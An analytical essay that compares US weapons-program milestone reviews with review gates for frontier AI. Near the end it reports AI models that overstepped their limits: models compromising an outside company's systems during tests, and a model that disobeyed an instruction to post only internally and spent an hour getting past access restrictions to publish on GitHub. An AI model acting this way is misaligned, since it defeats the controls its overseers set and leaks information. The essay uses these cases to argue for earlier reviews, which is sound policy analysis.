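# Staged approval gates for frontier AI: what the record of US weapons programs suggests

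## What an approval gate is, in weapons programs and in AI companies

A staged approval gate is a point in a project where work must stop until a named authority decides, on stated evidence, whether it may continue. Organisations that build large things use gates because projects become more expensive to abandon as they progress. Abandoning a half-built submarine, for example, costs far more than abandoning a paper study. The US Department of Defense has put its weapons programs through gates for decades. Developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability so far, now use gates too, and a 2026 US executive order addressed government review of models before release.

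Reviewers at a weapons gate mostly want to know whether a weapon will work at the planned cost, while those at an AI gate mostly want to know whether a working system is safe. A lesson from the defense record may therefore hold for one part of an AI gate and fail for another, which is a good reason to compare gates part by part.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits US federal programs for Congress. Its reports are the main public record of how weapons gates have worked, because the department's own decision papers mostly stay inside the government. The law requires GAO to examine the most expensive programs every year, and its auditors see program documents and interview officials. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the 24th in the series, covers 104 programs. Much of its data comes from the department and its program offices, 72 of which received a questionnaire.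 GAO judged the cost and schedule figures reliable enough to publish, but many other points depend on what managers report about their own work.

### The six parts of a gate

A gate has a position in the project, a threshold, a body of evidence, a reviewer, a set of possible decisions, and a consequence if the reviewer refuses. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) examined how six commercial firms and five weapons programs had brought 23 new technologies into their products, and its account of Ford includes all six parts. At Ford, a science and technology group developed new devices, and the managers of each car program chose whether to take them. The gate was at the handover from the group to the car program. The threshold was a set of standards both sides had agreed on, plus the car program's own cost objectives. The evidence came from a maturation process that every new technology went through.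 The reviewers were the product managers, who could accept a technology or refuse it. The Jaguar team refused a night vision system that was nearly finished and appeared to work, because it cost too much, and the system was left out of the car.

Each part can vary. A gate's position determines what the reviewer can still change, which is less after contracts are signed than before. The threshold may be a number, a demonstration or a judgement. The evidence may come from the people who want to proceed or from someone with no stake in the answer. Besides approving or refusing, a reviewer can usually attach conditions, send the work back, shrink the project, or grant a waiver, which is formal permission to pass without meeting one of the requirements. For a refusal to have any effect, work has to stop and somebody has to bear the delay.

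### From Milestone A to Milestone C

Large US weapons programs follow the main route in the Department of Defense's instruction *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020, last amended in November 2021). A program counts as large if it is expected to spend at least $525 million on research, development and testing, or about $3.1 billion on procurement, in 2020 dollars. The route has three main gates, Milestones A, B and C, with smaller decision points in between.

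One official, the milestone decision authority, decides at each gate. The department makes this person the "sole and final decision authority"; boards and staff may only advise. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 4204*, the job goes by default to the service acquisition executive, the senior buying official of the military department that manages the program. The Secretary of Defense can name somebody else in certain cases, for example when a program involves several military services, when its unit cost has grown past a legal limit, or when the Secretary thinks another official would get better results. So the official who decides normally works for the organisation that wants the weapon, just as an AI company's internal reviewers work for the company whose models they review.

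Before Milestone A, a program is little more than a military need and a comparison of ways to meet it. The program manager brings the review a strategy for acquiring the system, a description of the risks and a plan for reducing them. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 4251*, the decision authority must confirm that it has considered, among other factors, whether each known risk has such a plan and whether the resources for the next phase will be enough. Once approved, the program enters technology maturation and risk reduction, a phase in which companies, normally several in competition, demonstrate the new technologies. Approval commits the department to an approach and to paying for that phase, but not to building the weapon. The authority also sets the criteria for leaving the phase and entering the next one, before anyone has seen the results that will be judged against them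 at Milestone B.

The department makes its main commitment to a program at Milestone B. Approval formally starts the program, moves it into engineering and manufacturing development, and commits the money for that phase's contracts. It also sets a baseline for expected cost, schedule and performance. GAO generally treats the cost estimate from this point as the first full one and measures later cost growth against it. The same decision sets the size of the first production batch and the technical events that must happen before Milestone C.

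Milestone B requires correspondingly more evidence. The Department of Defense wants programs to demonstrate that every source of risk, from technology and manufacturing to cost and security, is low enough to justify the commitment. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 4252* adds more than a dozen factors for the authority to consider, including a preliminary design review, reasonable estimates of cost and schedule, and technology demonstrated "in a relevant environment". Congress must receive a written record of the decision within 15 days. If the program later changes in a way that undermines the basis for approval, the program manager must report the change immediately, and the authority may rescind the approval.

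At Milestone C, the authority decides whether production can begin. The authority considers test results, the stability of the production design, software maturity, manufacturing risks and funding. A program that passes may start low-rate initial production, a small first batch, some of which goes into realistic operational tests. Full-rate production needs a further decision, and for the largest programs the Pentagon's director of operational testing first gives an opinion on whether the weapon is effective, suitable and survivable.

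Ships and spacecraft fit this sequence badly because each one costs too much to build solely as a test prototype. The department instead tests the first one built and then puts it into service. The instruction therefore lets these programs combine Milestones B and C, with extra decision points before later production commitments. For any program, decision authorities can adapt the timing and scope of reviews to the product, but they cannot waive a legal requirement unless the law that imposes it allows them to.

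The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, is changing this system. Its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 directs the acquisition system to "accept more risk" and to move from a culture of compliance to one of speed. The military services began rewriting their own policies in 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published in December 2026, puts the average wait for a new weapon at 12 years. The three milestones have so far survived. In mid-2026, the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the department's acquisition university, still listed the 2021 text as the latest version of the policy for the main route. Most of the evidence on how gates perform predates these reforms, so it describes a slower and more heavily documented system than the one now taking shape.

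### The readiness scale

Reviewers at these gates usually describe how finished a technology is by its technology readiness level, or TRL. The scale runs from 1, where scientists have observed and reported the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has worked in real operations. Four levels matter most for the gates. The definitions below are from GAO's annual assessment.

| Level | Definition | What it looks like |
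|---|---|---|
| 3 | "Analytical and experimental critical function and/or characteristic proof of concept" | Laboratory studies of separate elements that nobody has yet joined together |
| 6 | "System/subsystem model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment" | A representative prototype in a high-fidelity laboratory or simulated operations |
| 7 | "System prototype demonstration in an operational environment" | A prototype near the planned system, in an aircraft, in a vehicle or in space |
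| 9 | "Actual system proven through successful mission operations" | The final system under mission conditions |

The difference between levels 6 and 7 is that level 6 specifies a "relevant" environment, which can be a good simulation, while level 7 specifies an "operational" one, which is the real setting. NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory were already using the scale when GAO studied it in 1999. The laboratory accepted level 6 as tolerable risk for launching a weapons program and level 7 for entering engineering and manufacturing development. GAO found that readier technologies were associated with better cost and schedule results. It advised the whole Defense Department to adopt the scale or something like it, and to require roughly level 7 before committing to develop and produce a weapon. The present law on Milestone B uses "relevant", the term for levels 5 and 6, so on paper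 the legal test is less strict than what GAO recommended.

### The life of a frontier model

A frontier model begins with a large training run, in which a developer passes an enormous amount of text and other data through a neural network, typically for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A gate could stand before the large run, when the developer commits the computing power. A reviewer could not test the model yet, but would have forecasts from smaller models and a plan for handling surprises. This is close to what a decision authority has at Milestone A, though the money at stake looks more like that at Milestone B. A gate could also stand partway through the run, because developers save copies of the model as training proceeds and can test them before continuing.

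Testing comes next, although it overlaps with training. Staff, and sometimes outside specialists, check what the model can do and how it behaves. For example, they test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it ignores instructions when doing so helps it complete a task. Several developers have published capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will need stronger safeguards. A developer may also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting.

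The gate between testing and internal deployment is easy to leave out. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before any outside release or without one. While a missile waiting for its production decision sits on a test range, a model at the same stage may be writing the company's software, running experiments and using credentials for its network. If a company reviews a model only before customers get it, the review comes after some of the exposure. A gate before internal deployment would need its own threshold, because misuse by strangers matters less there and the model's own conduct inside the company's systems matters more.

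Limited access follows, usually for selected partners or testers. This is already external release, since people outside the developer can use the model, but the developer knows who they are and can withdraw their access. The closest stage in a weapons program is low-rate initial production, when a small number of real users find problems that range testing missed. A gate between limited access and general release could draw on what early users find, provided the limited period is long enough for them to find anything. General release opens the model to the public, either through the developer's own service or as a downloadable file of model weights (the numbers that training produced). The choice matters to a reviewer because the developer can switch off a service but cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

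After releasing a model, developers may retrain it, connect it to new tools, or let it work for longer without supervision, and any of these updates can change what it can do. A gate at this stage would reopen an earlier approval when the basis for it has changed. The law on Milestone B already does something similar by requiring the program manager to report changes and allowing the approving authority to rescind its approval. For AI, the harder part is deciding which changes should reopen an approval, because developers make small ones all the time.

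Model development has no real equivalent of the production phase. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so there is no decision to commit a factory to producing it, and customers often receive the same model that the testers examined. In that respect a frontier model resembles the first ship of a class more than a missile. Frontier models are also developed much faster than either. A three-month review would add little to a 12-year program, but it could take up most of the time before a model's successor is ready.

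The difference in what reviewers look for also affects how the gates can be judged afterwards. When a decision authority lets a weapon through too early, the mistake tends to show up as delay and extra cost, which auditors can count. An AI reviewer's mistake may cause a rare and serious harm, or may go unnoticed for a long time while the model sells well. The two kinds of review overlap, since weapons reviewers also consider security and survivability, and AI companies also hold back models that perform poorly. But a record made up mostly of budgets and delivery dates is better evidence of whether reviewers stop unready work than of whether they recognise dangerous work.

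Having an approval gate does not guarantee that problems will be caught. Until December 2024, the law on Milestone B required certifications before approval, with a waiver for critical national security needs. Congress then rewrote it so that the decision authority only has to confirm that the listed factors "were considered". Congress also removed the waiver, perhaps because officials who only have to consider the factors do not need one. A careful official can use the list to hold back a program whose technology does not work yet, but on a plain reading of the U.S. Code, a hurried one could go through the same list, sign the same record and let the program proceed. A reviewer at an AI company with test results and a safety case could also do either, so gates for frontier AI might catch problems or might mostly produce documents.

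## What happened to weapons programs that started with unready technology

Much of the case for gates comes from comparing weapons programs that waited for their technology to mature with programs that did not. GAO has made this comparison repeatedly since 1999, and the programs that started with immature technology generally did worse. It is harder to say how much of the difference the technology caused. An economist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs federally funded research centers, has traced much of the trouble to competition for money. And even if readiness matters as much as GAO thinks, a gate will not necessarily make programs ready.

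### The 1999 comparison

For its 1999 study, GAO asked the managers of 23 technologies to rate how ready each had been when it entered a product's design. Nineteen of the technologies belonged to five weapons programs, and the other four came from Ford and Hughes. The ratings ranged from level 2 to level 9. Products whose key technologies started at level 6 or higher met their cost and schedule targets or were on course to. Weapons programs that accepted technologies at level 5 or lower had significant cost increases and delays.

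GAO could report cost and schedule results for only four products, because three of the five weapons programs had not been in development long enough.

| Product | Readiness levels at launch | Cost growth | Schedule slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant antiarmor submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8 | None | None |

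The brilliant antiarmor submunition was an Army weapon designed to find moving tanks from far away by their noise. When the program began, its acoustic sensor existed only in paper studies (level 2). The infrared seeker, warhead, data processor and inertial measurement unit (which tracks a weapon's own motion) were at level 3. These technologies had not gone through the Army's science and technology organisations, so the program manager had to accept them with little information about their condition. The Army first built a prototype of the acoustic sensor more than six years after the program began, when it was already in engineering and manufacturing development. Program officials attributed the cost growth and delay at least partly to unknowns about the new technologies.

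The Comanche is more useful as evidence because its technologies started at different levels of maturity within the same program. The engine and rotor started at level 5, while the integrated avionics and the infrared night-vision system started at level 3. About ten years later, neither the avionics nor the infrared system had passed level 5, and both had added to the program's costs and delays. The engine and rotor caused fewer problems and contributed little to the overrun. All four had the same customer and program budget, so those cannot explain the difference. The helicopter's overall figures are weaker evidence, since GAO noted that changes to its scope, funding and pace had also raised costs.

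The commercial results look better partly because the companies' schedules were measured from a later point. Ford worked on voice controls for more than ten years before putting them in the Jaguar, and Hughes put off its satellite for a solar cell technology that also took more than ten years to mature. None of that time counts as a schedule slip, because it came before the companies had promised a product. The Pentagon usually launched a program while technology development was still going on, so it made its promises earlier and more of the development delays could count as slips. GAO would answer that firms do well because they promise late. A delay costs much less when it holds up a small laboratory team than when it holds up a large engineering force. GAO cited industry experts who estimated that fixing a problem before product development costs about a tenth as much as fixing it later.

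The managers also rated their technologies after they knew how the projects had turned out, and a manager whose sensor had caused years of delay may have remembered it as less mature than it seemed at the time. GAO chose firms known for developing products quickly, and chose weapons programs partly to include some with known problems. The submunition was also a harder project than the Jaguar. A weapon that has to detect tanks by sound from far away will tend to start with less mature technology and to run late, even if its managers make no mistakes. The 1999 study is good evidence that low readiness is a warning sign, but it doesn't show how much cost growth the Army would have avoided by waiting.

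### Larger samples

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) assessed 52 programs worth more than $850 billion. Research and development costs grew by an average of 34.9 percent from the first full estimate in programs that began with immature technologies, compared with 4.8 percent in those that began with mature technologies.

This is a large gap, and a sample of 52 programs is much stronger evidence than four products. But many of the programs were unfinished, and GAO noted in the same assessment that most cost growth had historically appeared after the critical design review, when engineers settle the detailed design. A program that had not reached that review could have most of its cost growth still ahead of it. The figures also leave out procurement, which usually costs several times as much as development.

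GAO's later assessments show how a policy can look better than it is when the programs under it are still young. In 2018, GAO found that programs begun since major reforms in 2010 had kept to their cost estimates better than older ones, even though most were proceeding without key knowledge about their technology, design or production. A year later, GAO reported that these newer programs were showing cost growth too, so the 2018 finding was weak evidence that such knowledge mattered less than GAO thought.

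GAO has also run statistical tests of eight practices, including testing a prototype and completing a preliminary design review before development, on 15 programs in 2018 and 17 in 2019. Three of the eight were associated with significantly lower cost and schedule growth, including demonstrating all critical technologies in a relevant environment, close to their final form, before development started. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020), however, no longer listed technology maturity as statistically significant. It listed completing the preliminary design review before development, releasing at least 90 percent of design drawings by the critical design review, and testing an integrated prototype by then. Unit costs fell by 13.1 percent on average in programs that completed the preliminary design review before development and rose by 33.6 percent in programs that did not.

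With samples this small, a few programs can move a practice on or off the list, so the 2020 result does not show that technology maturity stopped mattering. GAO called the earlier analysis exploratory. The practices also tend to occur together. A well-run program with a modest design will find it easier to mature its technology, finish its drawings and stay on budget, and 17 programs are too few to separate these effects. Still, GAO has a plausible mechanism, and its results mostly agree across different sets of programs over more than two decades, which is enough to treat low readiness as a real risk. The seven-to-one ratio from 2006 is a much less reliable estimate of what waiting would save.

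### How the middle tier let unready programs in

The most recent evidence comes from the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route that Congress required the Pentagon to set up. Its programs follow either a rapid prototyping or a rapid fielding path and are supposed to deliver within two to five years. They are generally exempt from the department's traditional acquisition and requirements processes. Some cost as much as the largest programs on the main route, but the law does not count them as major defense acquisition programs, so they can begin without passing Milestone B.

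In its July 2026 assessment, GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. GAO counts a technology as immature at level 6 or lower, except on satellites, where level 6 counts as mature because testing in space is so difficult. Some of the technologies were at level 3 or 4. GAO also counted 11 programs that had started without identifying any critical technologies. One was the XM30, an Army infantry fighting vehicle. The Army did not identify its critical technologies until seven years after designating it a middle-tier program, and only then could it find that several were immature.

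The department's policy made it easy to admit programs with unready technology to the middle tier. It describes the tier as a route for capabilities mature enough to prototype or field within five years, and as unsuitable for programs that are mainly developing technology. But it sets no minimum readiness level, and it also allows programs to use the tier to mature a capability faster before they move to another route. Officials could therefore cite the policy either to admit a program at readiness level 4 or to exclude it, but those who wanted to exclude it had no required level to cite.

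The department also had a financial reason to use the route this way. In 1999, GAO found that the Pentagon's science and technology organisations usually had funding to take a technology only to about level 5. Weapons programs had much larger budgets, so joining one was often the only way to pay for the remaining work. The problem seems to have persisted. In 2026, GAO concluded that the department had largely used the middle tier to develop immature technologies it considered important, and that these programs had no other way to get the technology ready.

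The results so far are poor for a route designed for speed. Two hypersonic weapons programs with immature technologies, Conventional Prompt Strike and the Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile, have each delayed moving to the next stage by at least a year. The program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber has left the middle tier and expects to take another seven years to provide an initial capability, 14 in total. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered the fielding path with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years.

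The F-15EX is also a new version of a fighter the Air Force has flown since the 1970s, while a hypersonic missile has to work under conditions that few weapons have faced. So comparing middle-tier programs has the same problem as the 1999 comparison, because the less mature programs were usually trying to do something harder. Starting a *prototyping* program with unready technology is also defensible, because engineers use prototypes to find out whether an idea works. If the department spends a modest amount on a prototype, learns that it is not worth pursuing and stops, the route has arguably served its purpose. GAO's criticism is strongest where the department promised a usable weapon in five years and planned around having it.

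The 12-year average wait for a new weapon, which also appears in this assessment, reflects the slowness of the main route more than the delay caused by starting with immature technology. It covers major programs on that route, from program start to initial capability. GAO calculated that 43 programs that had already delivered took about 11 years on average, and that 17 that had yet to deliver were expected to take more than 12. The 12-year average leaves out six programs that have yet to set a new delivery date, so it will probably rise. Immature technology is one cause of the delays GAO recorded, along with faulty software and poor test results. The long wait helps explain why officials wanted a faster route.

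### Budgets and optimistic promises

All of these comparisons measure cost growth against an estimate, and an estimate can be too low because someone had a reason to make it so. In *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, McNicol (2018) examined when this was most likely to happen. McNicol compared the final unit costs of 156 completed programs with the costs projected when they passed Milestone B, or its equivalent at the time, between fiscal years 1965 and 2009, adjusting for inflation and changes in the number bought. Unlike GAO's 2006 figure, this measure includes procurement and covers only completed programs.

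McNicol then sorted the programs by whether defense money was tight or plentiful when they passed the gate. The turning points were large political events, such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Unit costs grew by an average of 42 percent in programs that started when money was tight, compared with 15 percent in those that started when it was plentiful. The pattern held in both budget cycles, with growth of 46 percent compared with 18 percent in the earlier one, and 37 percent compared with 2 percent in the later one.

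McNicol's explanation is that programs compete hardest for funding when budgets are tightest. A program office that gives a realistic cost estimate may lose its place in the budget to one that gives an optimistic estimate, so programs with optimistic estimates are more likely to be funded. The contract then describes a more expensive system than the budget covers, which McNicol compares to ordering a Cadillac with the budget for a Chevrolet.

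However, among programs that passed the gate when budgets were tight after 1969, those that finished before budgets recovered had average cost growth of 15 percent, while most of those that continued into better years averaged 45 percent. Some of the programs that continued probably used the new money to pay for what they had originally promised, and others to buy more. For 45 programs that began between 1987 and 2002, McNicol roughly divided the average cost growth of 37 percent by cause. About 12 percentage points came from decisions to change what the program would deliver, about 21 from unrealistic baselines, and at most 4 from poor management and outside events.

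This can sound like a rival to GAO's explanation, but the two are compatible. Assuming that a level 3 sensor will be ready on time is one way to make a baseline unrealistic. McNicol (2019), in *A Reduced Form Model of Cost Growth of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, sets out the connection in three steps:

1. The program manager decides what cost will get the program funded. Call it C = f(W, R), where W is how intense the competition for funds is and R is the set of policies the manager believes are binding. As W rises, C falls.
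2. The manager adjusts the program's characteristics until its estimated cost comes down to C. Each characteristic is xᵢ = gᵢ(C, R). One might be the maturity of the technology, and another the overlap between development and production.
3. Those characteristics determine the eventual overrun, h(x₁, …, xₙ), which the model divides by the cost projected at Milestone B to get the rate of cost growth.

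Substituting the first two equations into the third gives an overrun that depends only on W and R. Technology maturity may still have caused much of the overrun, but it doesn't appear in the final equation because it is an intermediate step between the budget pressure and the overrun. On this view, GAO studies the immediate causes of cost growth, and McNicol studies why managers accept them.

McNicol estimated a version of this model on 149 programs. Predicted cost growth was about 29 percentage points lower for programs that started when money was plentiful. The whole model accounted for 26 percent of the variation between programs, which McNicol considers high for data of this kind. The rest comes from other factors, including differences in technology that budgets and policy do not explain. McNicol did not test readiness levels, and GAO's averages do not adjust for budget conditions, so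 neither source shows how large one effect is compared with the other. McNicol argues that simply adding technology maturity to the equation would muddle the question, and suggests checking directly whether managers accept riskier technology when money is tight.

The model implies that if the Pentagon's reviewers had rejected every unrealistic plan, budget conditions at the start of a program would not have affected cost growth through this route, however much managers wanted to submit such plans. McNicol concludes that the funding effect could exist only if managers could sometimes break some rules, or if the rules had large gaps.

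### Whether a gate makes programs ready

The evidence so far supports the claim that readiness predicts outcomes, though it is uncertain how strongly. Proposals for gates usually also depend on the claim that having a gate makes programs ready. Readiness levels can predict outcomes very well even while officials keep approving programs that score badly. A gate constrains programs only if those that score badly wait, change their plans or stop.

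The main route's gates have often let programs through before they met GAO's criteria for readiness. In its 2017 assessment, GAO found that only one of four programs that had recently entered system development met all the applicable criteria, and incomplete technology was among the shortfalls. In 2019, GAO found that most of the 45 programs it examined had gone into development, through design review and into production without completing the key practices for each point. GAO's criteria are stricter than the department's, so these programs were not necessarily breaking any rule, but the official gates were not enforcing the standard that GAO's evidence is about.

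McNicol's 2018 study describes something closer to an experiment. In 1964, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara introduced the first department-wide gates. Programs needed the Secretary's approval to pass each milestone, and his staff reviewed information that the programs submitted. Unit costs grew by an average of 74 percent in the 16 completed programs that started under this system between 1965 and 1969. In July 1969, Deputy Secretary David Packard kept the gates but added a phase for demonstrating critical technologies before full development, under the slogan "fly before you buy". He also ended the use of contracts that fixed the price of both development and production before development began. Unit costs grew by an average of 35 percent in programs that started between 1970 and 1982.

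The improvement came mainly from having fewer disastrous programs. McNicol attributes a substantial part of it to the change in contracts, and thinks the demonstration phase and a better-specified review process plausibly explain much of the rest. The earlier group had only 16 programs and several reforms took effect together, so nobody can measure how much each contributed. But both groups went through gates, so gates alone cannot explain the difference. Packard gave programs time and money to demonstrate their technology before the gate, so reviewers could more realistically ask for the results. The many policy changes from 1980 to 2009 brought no further statistically significant improvement.

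The successful cases in the 1999 study fit this reading. GAO found that their managers could wait for a technology or give up a requirement. For example, when a new weapon ejection system for the Virginia-class submarine did not mature as expected, the Navy used an existing one. Most weapons managers had less freedom. If they asked for another year to mature a technology, they could lose the funding planned for the next phase, and possibly the whole program. Such managers would have trouble meeting a rule that required level 7 at the start, because the money to get from level 5 to level 7 would only arrive once the program had started.

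A binding rule could also make the measure less reliable. The ratings that managers gave GAO in 1999 had no consequences. At a real gate, the difference between level 6 and level 7 could decide whether a program keeps its funding, so it would matter a great deal who assigns the level.

The department generally agreed with GAO's 1999 advice to wait until technology reached roughly level 7. In July 2026, GAO recommended that programs on fast routes such as the middle tier either start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately, and the department agreed again. The second option matters at least as much as the first, because it lets work on unready technology continue outside the program.

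For frontier AI, the same distinction means that a company needs evidence on whether its tests predict harmful behaviour and on whether it holds models back when they do badly on those tests. The first question is scientific, but the second is about the company, and better tests will not settle it. The middle tier suggests looking closely at any fast route, such as early access for selected partners, to see whether the policy sets a minimum result or only describes the kind of model the route is for. If McNicol is right about competition, a company's most informative decisions will be those it makes just after a rival releases something better, when it has the most to gain from reading its tests optimistically. The company also needs something like Packard's demonstration phase, with time and computing power set aside for fixing a model that fails. Otherwise its reviewers will face the same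 choice as the submunition's manager, who had to accept the technology in the state it was in.

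## When in development each review should come

Packard's demonstration phase gave reviewers a technology's test results while they could still act on them cheaply, a combination reviewers rarely have. Early in a project, when they could save most of the money and prevent most of the harm, they have little more than forecasts. By the time they can test something close to the finished product, most of the money has been spent and some of the harm may already have happened.

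### How an unbiased review can pass a bad project

Suppose a project will cost $1 billion in total. Its backers once expected it to be worth more than that, but its expected value, after subtracting the expected harm, has fallen to $300 million. A reviewer deciding whether work continues should ignore the money already spent, since no decision can bring it back, and compare the $300 million with the cost of finishing.

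| Still to spend at the review | Overall loss if work stops | Overall loss if work continues | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 million | $200 million | $700 million | Stop |
| $300 million | $700 million | $700 million | No difference |
| $100 million | $900 million | $700 million | Continue |

With $800 million still to spend, the reviewer should stop the project, because finishing it would cost more than the $300 million it would be worth. If the review comes when only $100 million is left to spend, the reviewer should approve it, because finishing now costs less than that. The project is equally bad and the reviewer equally honest in both cases, but the later review leads to a loss $500 million larger. Once the developer has spent more than $700 million, no unbiased reviewer would stop the project on these figures. A developer who fears a refusal therefore has a reason to spend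 quickly.

An earlier review helps only if the reviewer can tell by then what the project is worth. Suppose that with $800 million left to spend, the evidence fits a value of $300 million and a value of $1.5 billion equally well. The average is $900 million, so a sensible reviewer approves. If the true value is $300 million, but testing reveals this only when $100 million is left to spend, the later reviewer approves too, and the project loses $700 million despite two honest reviews.

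This is why it can be worth paying a lot for early evidence, as in Packard's demonstration phase. In the example, approving on the forecasts alone gains $100 million on average, the $900 million of expected value minus the $800 million still to spend. If a test could reveal the true value first, the reviewer would continue only in the good case. That gains $700 million half the time, or $350 million on average, so the test would be worth up to the $250 million difference.

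A low remaining cost can justify finishing a project only if the project's benefits would exceed its harms. If a model would bring $600 million in benefits and cause $900 million in expected harm, a reviewer should refuse it even when finishing costs nothing. A late review of a dangerous system can therefore still work, however much the developer has spent, provided that the reviewer counts harm to outsiders and that the harm has not happened yet. Weapons programs mostly show how reviewers lose leverage as money is spent, but the timing of AI reviews should depend more on when the harm can start.

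### The F-35

The Pentagon plans to buy 2,470 F-35s, stealth fighters built by Lockheed Martin. It expects to spend more than $2 trillion modernising, operating and maintaining them over 77 years, according to GAO. The Pentagon bought the aircraft for years before finishing the operational tests that are supposed to precede full-rate production. This overlap between testing and production is known as concurrency.

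According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018), the Defense Department planned to decide on full-rate production in October 2019 and resolve some critical deficiencies afterwards, although its own policy was generally to resolve them first. Program officials thought it reasonable to fix some problems while production continued. The decision was then delayed, largely because the program could not finish a simulator it needed for the last tests. The program completed its final open-air weapons trial in June 2021 but still had 64 simulated trials to run, according to Flying's *Snowballing Delays In F-35 Development Lead To Increased DOD Risk, GAO Says*. By then, Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 700 aircraft to US and foreign customers. GAO calculated that at the planned rate of up to 152 a year, the department would buy about 800 aircraft, or about a third of its fleet, before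 the decision. GAO later recorded that the program reached full-rate production in March 2024, more than four years after the original date.

GAO worried mainly about the cost of later fixes. When testing reveals a fault, the department has to correct it on every aircraft already built, which costs more than fixing it before production, and the extra cost grows with each delivery. As a hypothetical example, if a fix cost $1 million more on a finished jet than on the production line, 700 jets would add $700 million, and each further year of production could add another $152 million. Defense One (2022) reported GAO's warning that hundreds of jets, including some that Lockheed Martin had not begun to build, would need expensive work to install systems that would not be ready until at least 2029.

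Officials also had less and less to decide at the gate, because in practice the yearly orders committed the money before the milestone. An official who refused full-rate production in 2022 could not have undone the purchase of the aircraft already delivered, and the department could have kept buying up to 152 a year without that approval.

Even after the program passed, the aircraft leaving the factory were not ready. The operational tests had covered an earlier version of the jet, and Lockheed Martin was now fitting new hardware and software called Technology Refresh 3. In April 2024, a month after the program reached full-rate production, its head, Lieutenant General Michael Schmidt, told a House panel that the upgrade had "taken too long to deliver". New jets were going straight from the factory into storage, and Air & Space Forces Magazine attributed the delay to concurrency. The Pentagon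 had stopped accepting new F-35s for a year, according to Defense One (2025), and when it resumed in July 2024 it took jets with a cut-down version of the software. Production continued even while the Pentagon was refusing the finished jets.

Block 4, the larger set of improvements that depends on this hardware, was five years late and $6 billion over its original estimate by 2025, according to GAO figures reported by KERA News (2025). The $6 billion overrun is for the upgrade, not for repairing finished jets, and overlapping work is only one possible cause. But GAO had warned about this overlap too, when it advised the department to finish testing the previous software version before asking contractors for Block 4 proposals.

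Concurrency has a reasonable defense. A production line that waits for the last test still has workers and suppliers to pay, the services have to fly older fighters for longer, and pilots find faults that testers miss. If most faults are cheap to fix, building early can be the better choice. The F-35 is also only one program, and nobody knows what it would have cost if the tests had come first. But these arguments support building a small first batch much more strongly than they support buying a third of the fleet, because a small batch limits how many aircraft a bad test result can affect.

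Repair costs are the part of the weapons record that applies least to AI, because a developer that runs a model as a service can correct it for every user at once, which no aircraft manufacturer can do. But the correction doesn't undo what the model has already done, so a reviewer should ask how many people and systems the model can reach before the review takes place.

### Before a training run

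A reviewer can prevent the most harm before a large training run, because nobody can misuse, steal or lose control of a model that does not exist. For the same reason, the reviewer has little evidence at that point, and it is better evidence about the safeguards than about the model. A reviewer can check whether the training computers are connected to the internet, but can only guess whether the model will try to use a connection.

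The safeguards matter because harm can begin before anyone proposes a release. OpenAI models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, during internal tests in 2026, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models gained access to real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

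OpenAI has since argued for a review at this stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI described full safety cases as something to build towards, and was still writing the framework that would turn its guidelines into rules. The word "continuing" is important because a reviewer partway through a run can use tests of a saved copy of the model, which provide better evidence than was available at the start, and stopping the run at that point would still save computing power.

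OpenAI set out a fuller policy that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI gave several reasons for controlling research tightly even though customers never see it. Models in research have not finished the safety training and reviews required for release. Researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than customers would, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. And during training, a model takes a vast number of actions that no person checks individually.

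But in such an early review, the reviewer can't tell harmless runs from dangerous ones. Suppose one run in 20 would produce a dangerous model and the forecasts don't show which. Refusing all 20 would lose 19 useful models, and approving them all would let the dangerous one through. Most reviewers will approve, so the conditions they attach matter more than the approval. Reviewers can specify how isolated the run must be and when the developer has to pause and test a saved copy of the model. The authority at Milestone A similarly sets exit criteria.

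### Before staff use

Once a company's staff start using a model, it can affect the company's systems and, through them, the outside world. A review at this point is too late to prevent an accident in training, but it can still prevent leaks of confidential data, damage to the company's software and unwanted actions on the internet. The reviewer also has test results from the model itself.

Those results can be misleading. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured.

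One failure occurred while the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. The contest's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, and the model followed those instead, spending about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had stopped at that point, so the restrictions had looked adequate. The leak did little damage, and OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but it could not undo the leak because other contestants had already seen the method and went on to use it.

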